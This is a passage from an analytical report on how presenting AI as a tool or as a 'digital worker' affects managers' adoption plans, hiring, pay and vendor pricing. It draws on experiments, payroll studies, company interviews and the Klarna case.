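With the AI employee label, the first reviewer catches only 30 percent but passes on 72 percent of the documents, so together they catch

30% + 72% × 70% × 37% = about 49 percent.

The extra reviews would make up for the weaker checking, but the firm would need 172 reviews for every 100 documents instead of 150, or about 15 percent more work. Calling AI an employee could therefore increase human work, at least until the firm decided the reviews were too expensive. If the second reviewer also checked less carefully because of the label, catching 30 percent of the remaining errors, the two reviewers together would catch only about 45 percent of all errors. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any second reviews, so nobody knows which outcome is closer to what happens in practice.

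Managers in the experiment also said whether their organisation should hire more people or spend the same money on improving its AI. In the tool group, 88 percent chose AI, and the AI employee label made almost no difference. The choice was hypothetical, and so many managers already favoured AI that the label could hardly have increased the share much. Neither Wiles and colleagues nor Ju and Aral measured whether any firm cut jobs.

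## How talk of replacing labour affects managers' and workers' plans

Managers hear many claims about AI and jobs long before their firm gives an AI agent a job title. Sellers tell them that AI will help their staff, or that they won't need to hire any. The heads of AI companies have predicted both mass unemployment and plenty of new work. Managers act on what they expect, so even before their firm uses AI, these claims could change how much of it they adopt and how many people they hire.

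### How companies describe AI to buyers

Microsoft calls the AI in Word, Excel and Outlook "Copilot", which implies that the user is still in charge. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company helps customers find new sources of revenue so that they can do more with the staff they have, rather than only cut costs, which often means cutting staff.

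Artisan, a start-up in San Francisco, has described its software in several ways. Its product Ava finds potential customers and emails them, which is much of the job of a business development representative, a junior salesperson. In 2024 BusinessCloud reported that Artisan was developing human-like "digital workers" that would join a team, unlike software that a team uses. On the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Artisan offers "AI employees" that do the work while people set the direction. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, wrote in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (2026) that Artisan also spent $2 million on billboards in San Francisco and New York with the slogan "Stop hiring humans".

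Carmichael-Jack now says that the slogan was about a kind of work, such as sending strangers the same email hundreds of times a week, and not about people in general. By his account, Ava handles the lists and emails while people make the phone calls, and Artisan sells a dialler for those calls. He wants customers to keep their existing team and get five times the output from it. In August 2026 Artisan retired the slogan and said it was hiring its first human business development representative.

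The same software could support either pitch. Suppose a firm has ten representatives who arrange 100 sales meetings a month, and Ava makes each of them five times as productive. The firm could arrange the same 100 meetings with two representatives, or 500 with all ten. However Ava is advertised, the firm will choose 500 only if there are enough customers worth meeting and senior salespeople to meet them.

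Carmichael-Jack says that in every deployment he has watched, the customer had more people in sales and marketing a year later. But he sells the software, and firms that buy software to find new customers are probably growing anyway. He also predicts that Artisan's one representative will outperform most companies' entire teams. If he is right, a firm with a limited market would need far fewer representatives.

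The work that Artisan leaves to people may also shrink. Carmichael-Jack says junior salespeople learn to sell by handling rejection and adjusting to the person they are talking to. But according to the Y Combinator profile, another of Artisan's AI employees already gives product demonstrations and handles objections.

It's unclear how seriously anyone should have taken Artisan's slogan. In IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*, Carmichael-Jack admits it was "mostly just for attention", and Artisan, which had 35 employees, was trying to hire 22 more. He credits the billboards with millions of dollars in recurring revenue, so talk of replacing people evidently didn't put off every buyer, though he doesn't say how much a milder slogan would have earned.

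### How AI leaders' language about jobs changed in 2026

The heads of the largest AI companies mostly became more optimistic about jobs in 2026, though Amodei went back and forth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why*, follows Amodei's statements over about a year. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

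By May, Amodei was instead arguing that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. That keeps everyone employed only if customers want about ten times as much of the work. In his June essay, he denied being a "prophet of doom" but wrote that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

At the same time, Anthropic published a policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which it wrote "We are not seeking job displacement" but acknowledged that some may be unavoidable. The framework recommends how the US government should respond to unemployment of about 5 percent, 10 percent or an unprecedented level. News coverage does not always preserve such careful wording. In September, Jassem (2026) presented Anthropic's three levels of disruption to newspaper readers under the headline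 *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, which resembles headlines from 2025.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his position more clearly. In May 2026 he told a banking conference that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level white-collar jobs AI would have eliminated by then, and that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026). He had let an AI answer his messages for a while, but went back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person. He later said on a podcast that the industry had talked too much about job losses and should present AI as a source of personal freedom (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*). Microsoft's AI chief also retreated from comments about automating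 white-collar work, Mousicos reported in June (*AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, 2026).

In 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the economist David Autor suggests two reasons for technology leaders' change in attitude. They may have noticed that the labour market was not changing as fast as they had expected. They may also have realised that it is bad business to say their product will destroy the economy. Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic's head of economics wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke.

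Some companies cut jobs while their leaders sounded more hopeful about AI's effect on employment. Mark Zuckerberg said that there should in theory be more jobs in future if companies make people more productive faster than they automate their work, but Meta had begun laying off 8,000 people in May. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that AI would shrink the company's workforce, but in February 2026 he talked about the jobs AI could create. In between, Amazon cut 16,000 jobs, which it says had nothing to do with AI.

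Chief executives in general also became less likely to expect job cuts. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share who thought investment in AI would cause large job losses fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026. Altman and Amodei may have influenced them, or they may have seen the same employment figures.

### An experiment with three videos

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested how talk of replacing labour affects managers' plans. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,995 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom who each supervised at least one employee. Each manager watched one of three videos, chosen at random. All three lasted about two minutes and had the same narrator.

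- The neutral video gave facts about AI companies, such as where OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices and what their products are called.
- The productivity video covered studies in which AI helped programmers finish tasks 56 percent faster and cut the time for writing tasks by 40 percent. It ended by suggesting that adopting AI now could put the manager's team at the forefront.
- The displacement video covered research suggesting that AI could automate more than half of the tasks in 46 percent of occupations, and that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. It ended with a warning that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team".

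The managers then rated how likely they were to start, expand, slow down or stop using AI in their team over the next year, and whether they would argue for more or less of it. They also said how they would change the number of people in their team's three most common roles, and whether they would argue for hiring or layoffs at a planning meeting. The analysis covers the 1,863 managers who answered enough of these questions. The table compares those who saw the displacement video with those who saw the neutral one.

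| | Change, in standard deviations | Managers below the neutral group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to adopt AI | −0.40 | About two in three |
| Willingness to argue for AI | −0.44 | About two in three |
| Staffing intentions | −0.2 | 58% |
| Willingness to argue for hiring over layoffs | About 0 | About half |

A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically lie from the average. If 100 managers who saw the neutral video were lined up from least to most eager to adopt AI, the average manager would stand at about 50th, and a manager who was 0.4 standard deviations less eager would stand at about 34th. On staffing, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations would move a manager from 50th to about 42nd. Merritt and colleagues note that similar experiments on climate policy, immigration and redistribution changed people's preferences much less.

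These figures don't show how many managers dropped a plan or how many jobs were at risk. Before the videos, about 70 percent of managers expected their team to use more AI over the coming year, and fewer than 3 percent expected it to use less. A manager well below the average might still have planned to expand the use of AI, but more slowly.

The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most managers probably already believed its message, since nearly three quarters said their teams used AI at least a few times a week. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the video raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations. A seller who promises higher productivity may therefore persuade mainly people who have not yet tried the product.

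### Why managers did not plan to swap people for AI

After watching the displacement video, managers planned, on average, for less AI and fewer people. If most of them had seen evidence that AI can do employees' work as a reason to buy it and cut costs, the video should have led them to plan for more AI. Some may still have wanted to replace workers with AI, but there were too few of them to outweigh the rest.

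After watching the displacement video, managers saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI. These two changes explain about 70 percent of the drop in planned adoption, but less than a quarter of the drop in staffing intentions. Merritt and colleagues speculate that the video also made managers more uncertain in general. A manager who had planned to hire two people and give them AI tools might then postpone both the hiring and the tools. Consistent with this, the video had a larger effect on managers who had expected to hire.

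Managers might also avoid hiring people they think they would have to dismiss once senior executives bring in AI. But the drop in staffing intentions came mostly from managers whose executives showed little support for AI, the opposite of what we would expect if this were the reason. The drop was also much clearer in the United States than in the United Kingdom, where it could be due to chance. The difference between the countries shrank, however, when Merritt and colleagues adjusted for the managers' circumstances.

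The managers did not become more willing to argue for layoffs, so many may have been thinking of leaving posts unfilled. If they acted on this, talk of AI replacing workers could make jobs harder to find at firms where AI does none of the work.

The study measured managers' intentions a few minutes after they watched a video and did not check what they did later. The staffing question began "If you had the authority or ability to do so", so the answers reflect what managers wanted as much as what they planned. The displacement video ended by mentioning that the manager's own staff could become unemployed, and some managers may have wanted to appear considerate. The productivity video ended with a push in the other direction but hardly changed the average answer, which suggests that managers were not simply agreeing with the narrator. However, most were already so keen on AI that they had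 little room to become keener.

In at least one place, the displacement video made AI sound more powerful than the research supports. The narrator said that a single industrial robot lowers local employment and wages by about one percent, but the original study estimated the effect of adding one robot for every thousand workers. A more accurate video might have worried managers less.

The biggest limitation in applying these results to product descriptions is that the videos were about AI in general. A manager who sees an advertisement for Ava is considering one tool for one kind of work, and may find it easy to separate from the future of white-collar jobs. The buyer may also be an executive who would benefit from a lower wage bill and never has to dismiss anyone in person. Such an executive could be attracted by the same promise to replace staff that alarms a team's manager. A software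 company could test how these descriptions affect purchases and hiring by presenting the same product to randomly chosen firms either as help for their current team or as an alternative to their next hire, then recording which firms bought it and how many vacancies they filled over the following year.

### Workers who delegate most are the most optimistic

Workers can also slow the adoption of a technology they expect to harm them. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers resisted a money-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it. Few factories adopted it, although it would clearly have paid off.

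Among people who already use AI a lot, however, those who hand it the most work seem to fear it least. In its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users how they expected AI to affect their work over the next year. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions and calculated the share that were automated, meaning the person handed over the task with little further input.

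People with a higher share of automated sessions expected AI to take on more of their tasks. They were also more optimistic about all six aspects of work in the survey: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The difference was largest for pay and finding a new job. Overall, 57 percent of respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable, and those with a higher share of automated sessions were more likely to say so.

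Delegating may have improved these people's prospects. Large majorities said that AI helped them work faster and take on a wider range of tasks. But the same pattern would appear if optimists delegate more. Suppose, with invented figures, that enthusiasts delegate 60 percent of their sessions and sceptics 20 percent, and that 80 percent of enthusiasts but only 30 percent of sceptics expect higher pay. Heavy delegators would then be much more optimistic than light ones, even if delegating had not changed anyone's expectations.

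Anthropic tried to account for differences in enthusiasm by adjusting for how long each person had used Claude, assuming that early users are more enthusiastic. The results hardly changed. But this measure is rough, because some people sign up early because their employer pays for it or they are worried about falling behind. The survey also missed people who had given up on Claude, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and stopped using it, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period.

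The respondents also differed greatly from the workforce as a whole. About 30 percent worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. Enthusiasm for AI seems less common outside such groups. In a poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, which 凤凰网科技 also reports, 77 percent of technology founders wanted the United States to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats. That poll was about national policy, so it does not show how many people fear for their own jobs.

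### Who decides what to delegate

Even these enthusiastic users were worried about other people's jobs. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38 percent of those (about 4 percent of all respondents) gave AI as a reason. But more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 percent chance of losing their job. Early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their jobs, and they also gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do.

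In Anthropic's earlier interviews with 81,000 Claude users, worry about displacement was also concentrated among early-career workers and in the occupations where Claude does the most work. This can be consistent with the optimism of heavy delegators, because people can often choose which of their own tasks to hand over, even though they can't choose how much of their occupation AI is able to do.

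Two support workers might use the same agent for the same share of their refund requests. One started using it on her own initiative and spends the hour it saves on difficult cases or on herself. The other's manager has announced that the agent will take over refunds by spring. Both would have the same share of automated sessions in Anthropic's data, but the second worker has much more reason to worry about her job.

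Experience of unemployment may also affect how people respond to AI. Among the managers who saw the neutral video, those who had been unemployed, or had a family member who had been, were less willing to adopt AI or argue for it. They may have found it easier to imagine what AI would mean for their staff.

There is less evidence that a change of wording alone makes people afraid. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, calling AI an employee had no significant effect on managers' worries about job security, but those managers were reading about an imaginary agent. A support worker who hears that a real tool will replace her might react more strongly. If the tool learns from the best workers' conversations, as the support assistant did, a firm that tells those workers it is meant to replace them gives them good reason to keep their best solutions out of its training data.

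## Whether design and framing show up in hiring and pay

Suppose a customer support centre employs 100 people, about 30 of whom leave each year, and buys an AI tool that drafts replies. Output per worker rises by 15 percent, as it did among the support workers Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. The number of people the centre hires that year depends on how many customers write in.

| Change in customer queries | Staff needed | New hires that year |
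|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 17 |
| Up 10 percent | 96 | 26 |
| Up 20 percent | 104 | 34 |

With no tool and no extra queries, the centre would have hired 30 people. In the first row, the work needs 13 percent fewer people, so the centre hires 43 percent fewer, but nobody loses a job. A tool can therefore affect job seekers well before it affects people who already have jobs. With the same tool and 20 percent more queries, the centre hires more than 30 people.

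In a customer support centre with 100 staff, a drafting tool that makes everyone 25 percent faster would leave enough work for 80 people, and so would an agent that resolves a fifth of the queries on its own. But the centre might keep all 100 and have some of them phone customers whose problems keep coming back. Its headcount would then stay the same, even though many people's jobs had changed.

### Young workers in American payroll records

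The most detailed recent evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company serving firms that together employ over 26 million workers in the United States. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths using ratings of how much of the work a language model could speed up. According to Anthropic, which uses the same ratings in its research, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could double its speed, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise.

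Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment for this age group in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

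By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. (The 13 percent in the displacement video that Merritt and colleagues showed to managers matches the headline figure in the first version of this study. That figure came from a different calculation, which adjusted for events at each firm, so the rise from 13 to 19 overstates the change.)

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers already in those occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. This matches the first row of the support centre example, where the firm shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

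### Employment where AI use is mostly automation

To see whether the way people use AI matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payrolls with Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies people's use of Claude as automation or augmentation. They estimated how employment growth varied across occupations with the amount of each type of use, holding total Claude use constant. The table is based on the March 2025 edition of the Index and shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure.

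| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The automation figures for the two youngest groups are very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for the youngest workers also seems stable, since the figure is −8.4 with later editions of the Index. The augmentation figures are statistically significant only for the two oldest groups, and the small gain for the youngest workers becomes a small loss with the later editions. The study's evidence linking automation to fewer jobs for young workers is therefore much stronger than its evidence linking augmentation to more jobs for them.

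This is the closest that employment data come to separating tools that assist from tools that replace, but it doesn't measure design. ADP's records do not identify the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms use AI or through what interface. They know only how Claude users in general handle the tasks of each occupation. People probably automate predictable tasks more often whatever the interface, and firms may have been hiring fewer juniors for predictable work anyway.

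The later editions also combine chat use with API use, where automation is far more common. An occupation could therefore score high on automation partly because firms built its tasks into their software, which would be an effect of the interface rather than of the tasks themselves. The combined figures cannot separate the two effects.

### Other explanations for the gap

Young people's prospects in these occupations could have worsened for reasons other than AI. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may have made firms less willing to hire beginners, who learn by sitting near colleagues. The pandemic disrupted the education of the people now entering graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each possibility. This time they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in firms they could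 follow from 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates hardly matter in these estimates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, had already argued in February that rates affect overall employment but don't explain the fall in entry-level hiring well. However, their measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

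The role of remote work is more disputed. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. They also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

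Education is the most serious difficulty, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and the gap that remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. Language models are good at the written, formal knowledge that people acquire at college, so adjusting for education might also remove some of AI's effect. Both readings fit the data, and there are few comparable jobs to test them on, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

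Employment in the exposed occupations was already falling relative to the least exposed ones before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among young people, this relative employment rose about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal. The end of a temporary boom would not explain the other 17, which came after November 2022 and took relative employment well below its level before the boom.

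The result is less certain for the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a national household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data for a similar period. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, so some of the missing junior workers may have found jobs at small businesses outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite work by Tucker at the Census Bureau, which finds a similar pattern by age and industry in government records. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

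### What has happened to pay

If firms need less of young workers' expertise, they might pay them less instead of hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or AI exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay rose slightly less in exposed occupations, for older workers as well as younger ones. The records exclude bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, so they would miss any effect of an AI tool on a support worker's performance bonus.

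Some tools raise the value of workers' expertise and others lower it, so their effects may also cancel out. An average across occupations would then show little change, even if the design of each tool mattered a great deal.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a study for the investment firm Apollo, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used Anthropic's data on actual AI use. Where people used AI most, they report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, while top earners showed no significant change.

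The studies measure different things. An occupation can hire fewer 22-year-olds while its total employment holds steady, so Edlich and Slok could easily miss the change in the payroll data. Their result on pay is harder to reconcile with the ADP records. Their method assumes that wages in exposed and less exposed occupations would otherwise have grown in parallel, a strong assumption for years that include the pandemic. It is too early to say whether AI has lowered pay.

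In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish records to look at who has actually adopted AI instead of which occupations could, and found small effects. Their work is a useful counterweight to the American payroll data, but a 2025 study cannot cover the agents that firms have adopted since. Small average effects in Denmark are also compatible with larger ones among young Americans in a few occupations.

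Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't can mislead, because adopters may already differ from other firms, and firms may stop hiring in anticipation of a tool they haven't installed yet. In their data, the decline for exposed young workers was sharpest in the American states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce. This is consistent with AI contributing to the decline, though those states may differ in many other ways.

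### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Payrolls show how many people firms employ but not why. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including start-ups built around AI, century-old businesses, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. The interviewees were talking to the company that supplies their AI, and none worked at companies that had stopped using Claude.

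About two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and a smaller number said they were hiring more. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that most of the reductions came from companies growing without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving posts empty when people resigned. According to a Chinese account, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), only two companies had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. Five others had dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI.

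These answers fit the payroll data and Wilmers and colleagues' finding that juniors make up a falling share of Anthropic's own technical hires. But nobody can observe the people a company would have hired without AI, so when six start-ups estimated that they would need four times as many staff on average without it, they were guessing. A growing company may also prefer to credit AI for hiring cuts it made for other reasons.

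The change affected contractors sooner than employees. Nine companies had reduced outside work in areas such as software development, customer service and law, much of it overseas. One financial company cut more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. A count of a firm's own employees would not include any of these contractors.

The companies introduced AI in three broad ways. At some, managers chose a process and tried to automate it. One company deployed an agent that checks documents against its approval rules, hoping to double the speed of its human reviewers. It also cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire the next year by more than 90 percent. Such a large cut is possible when a company expects to grow, because one that planned to go from 100 reviewers to 200 would need almost no new ones if the existing 100 worked twice as fast.

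The reviewers did not all work twice as fast. Some finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade them to accept double the workload and considered handing out gift cards. The company had reduced its hiring plan based on what the tool could do, before its workers were using it that way.

Companies that impose automation from the top also depend on the workers it threatens, because they need experts to write the instructions, design the process and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating to building their own coffin. In some workplaces, supervisors start the day with an AI-written report on each person's workload and errors, and can ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour.

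Elsewhere, employees experimented on their own initiative. A quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience built a program to monitor filtration rates. Faisal reports that, of about 100 pieces of AI-built software the researchers could classify, 80 percent automated work people had done by hand and 20 percent replaced existing software. Such tools can take over tasks without a manager deciding to automate a job, but they also create work. A large law firm dropped its plan to build a recruitment dashboard because buying one cost $30 to $100 a month, and someone would have had to maintain a homemade version. At another company, heavy users sent colleagues pages of AI-written instructions to decipher.

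Interviewees rated uses of AI highest when companies also reorganised the work. Some companies combined the roles of product manager, designer, developer and tester so one person could take a product from idea to release. At a construction company, a project manager used to phone every site each morning and compile a progress report. An AI agent now does this, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about more important problems. This automation left the manager with more skilled work because the company chose to use the time that way.

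The ratings can't show that reorganising made AI more valuable, because companies may reorganise only around tools that already work well. Combining four roles into one can also make the remaining job more interesting while reducing the number of jobs.

### Who benefits from the time saved

Interviewees said where the benefit went for some uses of AI. Huxiu reports that 55 percent of these uses raised the company's output or improved its products, 19 percent cut costs, and 7 percent benefited employees directly. Most of that 7 percent was less tedious work, while more time off accounted for 1 percent. These percentages are shares of examples, not money, and employees could still gain later if the company used its higher output to raise pay.

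Some workers therefore kept the benefit by hiding it. One executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend their ten free hours a week walking the dog. A private equity manager suspected that people at companies he had invested in were working roughly half days. A legal assistant did not want to share his method for getting good letters out of AI because it gave him an advantage over his colleagues. When two partners called him in to talk about his use of AI, he expected to lose his job, but they wanted to learn the method.

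Workers have a reason to be careful about reporting the time an AI tool saves them. Four people who each save ten hours of a 40-hour week have together freed up one full-time job. If they report the time, their employer can give them more work or leave the next vacancy unfilled. If they don't, the tool changes how they work but has no effect on hiring, and the company's records show no gain in output. A researcher who studied only what they did on their screens would therefore predict a larger effect on jobs than the payroll would show.

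### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that presented AI as a replacement for people and then changed its message. Its customer service assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of all chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In 2024 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That year it also reported that its workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in about twelve months. It had not replaced people who left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce the workforce to 2,000 (Finextra recounts both figures).

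The 700 is an estimate of the work the assistant did, while the 1,200 is the fall in Klarna's own employees across all roles. Klarna also used a few thousand outsourced customer service agents, so many of the people whose chats the assistant took over may have worked for other companies and not been included in Klarna's headcount.

Siemiatkowski also promised to raise employees' salaries faster as AI made Klarna more efficient, and said this had won them over (Fortune, 2024). Such a promise gives employees a reason to reveal the time they save instead of hiding it, but it doesn't help the outsourced agents or anyone Klarna no longer hires.

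In May 2025 Siemiatkowski changed course. Fortune (2025) reported that he told Bloomberg Klarna had given too much weight to cost, had ended up with "lower quality", and would invest in human support. Customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna's plans were narrower than the retreat from AI that many reports described. It began testing a system in which people log in and take customer service work remotely, much as drivers do with Uber. Siemiatkowski hoped these remote workers would eventually replace the outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. For its other staff, Klarna kept its policy of not replacing people who left.

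Klarna kept automating after its message changed. Later in 2025 Siemiatkowski described human support as a VIP service, with AI answering the easy questions, and by early 2026 Klarna said its assistant did the work of more than 850 agents, Sacra reports. The company had decided that some customers value talking to a person, which protects some human work. But flexible shifts picked up through an app may be less secure than the jobs they replace.

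Klarna's case does not establish how the company's language about AI affected employment. Klarna changed its technology, hiring policy and public message at about the same time, and there is no otherwise identical company that installed the same assistant but called it a helper for its agents. Klarna's decision to stop replacing employees who left would have reduced its workforce however it described the AI.

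### An experiment that would connect design to jobs

None of these studies randomly assigned a tool's design or description and then tracked employment. The experiments in earlier sections randomly assigned screens, labels and videos, but they measured behaviour or intentions over minutes or weeks. The payroll studies track employment for years but have no data on what workers saw on their screens.

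A company that sells customer support software could test whether design and framing affect hiring and pay by randomising what its new clients receive. Every support centre would get the same model at the same price, with the same training. Half would get a version that drafts replies for a worker to edit, and half a version that answers customers itself and passes difficult cases to a worker. Within each group, the company would describe the product to a random half of the managers as an assistant for their team and to the rest as a digital worker.

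Researchers would then follow each centre's payroll for at least two years, since a firm that shrinks by not replacing staff who leave will shrink slowly. They would record hires, departures, hours and total pay, including bonuses, and count contractors as well as employees. They would also track the number of customer queries, to see whether a centre kept its staff because of the design or because it had more work.

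The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

centres, where σ is the standard deviation of staff growth among centres and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. If growth typically varies by 20 percentage points and the design changes it by 5, then n is about 250. Because each centre has both a design and a description, the same 500 centres could test the two separately. Finding out whether the description matters more with one design than with the other would take about 2,000 centres, if that difference were also 5 points.

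Some managers would change the settings, for example by letting the drafting version send routine replies unedited. The researchers should still compare the centres by the version each originally received, because that comparison shows how a seller's default affects jobs after firms have adapted it.

Centres might also compete with each other. If those with one version won customers from those with the other, researchers would mistake jobs that had moved between centres for jobs that the design had saved. To measure the effect on total employment, they would have to give every competing firm in a market the same version and compare whole markets, which would require many more firms.

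## Why AI is often built to replace labour, and proposals to change that

The company in that imagined experiment sells both versions of its support tool at the same price. A real company would build whichever version it expected to earn more from, and several incentives favour the one that answers customers itself.

### Why savings on wages are easy to sell

Suppose a seller offers a support centre an AI agent that it says will do the work of five people, each costing $4,000 a month. The centre's finance director can check the $20,000 monthly saving against the payroll. A rival offers a drafting tool that helps workers notice which customers are about to leave. This tool might be worth more than $20,000 a month, but the director would have to estimate how many customers would have left without it.

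In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why managers prefer AI that replaces workers. Labour is the largest cost at most companies. Replacing a person with a machine in one existing task lets a firm leave the rest of its process unchanged, and makes the effect easy to test. A firm can also cut costs by itself, but it needs customers' cooperation to expand. Many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

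Brynjolfsson thinks building AI to replace labour limits what people gain from technology. If ancient Greek inventors had automated every existing job, such as herding sheep and weaving tunics, productivity would have soared. But living standards would still have been far below today's, because most of the things people now value did not yet exist.

The trap in Brynjolfsson's title, "The Turing Trap", is that workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and much of the political influence they would need to change course. He argues that technologists, managers and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate and too little to augment, though he does not oppose automation in general.

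### How pricing affects what sellers build

Software companies often charge for each person who uses a product. When Microsoft released Copilot for its Office software to businesses in 2023, it charged $30 per user per month. Other companies charge for completed work. In the same year Intercom, which makes customer service software, launched an AI agent at 99 cents for each query it resolved.

Suppose a support centre gets 10,000 queries a month and each worker can answer 1,000. The table compares what a seller would earn from charging $100 a month per worker with what it would earn from charging $1 for each query the AI resolves alone.

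| Queries the AI resolves alone | Workers needed | Monthly wages | Seller earns, per-user price | Seller earns, per-query price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $40,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 5,000 | 5 | $20,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 8,000 | 2 | $8,000 | $200 | $8,000 |

With the per-user price, the seller loses $100 a month for every worker the centre no longer needs, so it earns more from a tool that many workers use. With the per-query price, it gains $1,000 a month for every worker the AI makes unnecessary, and earns nothing when the AI passes a customer to a person. It therefore has a reason to make the button for reaching a person hard to find.

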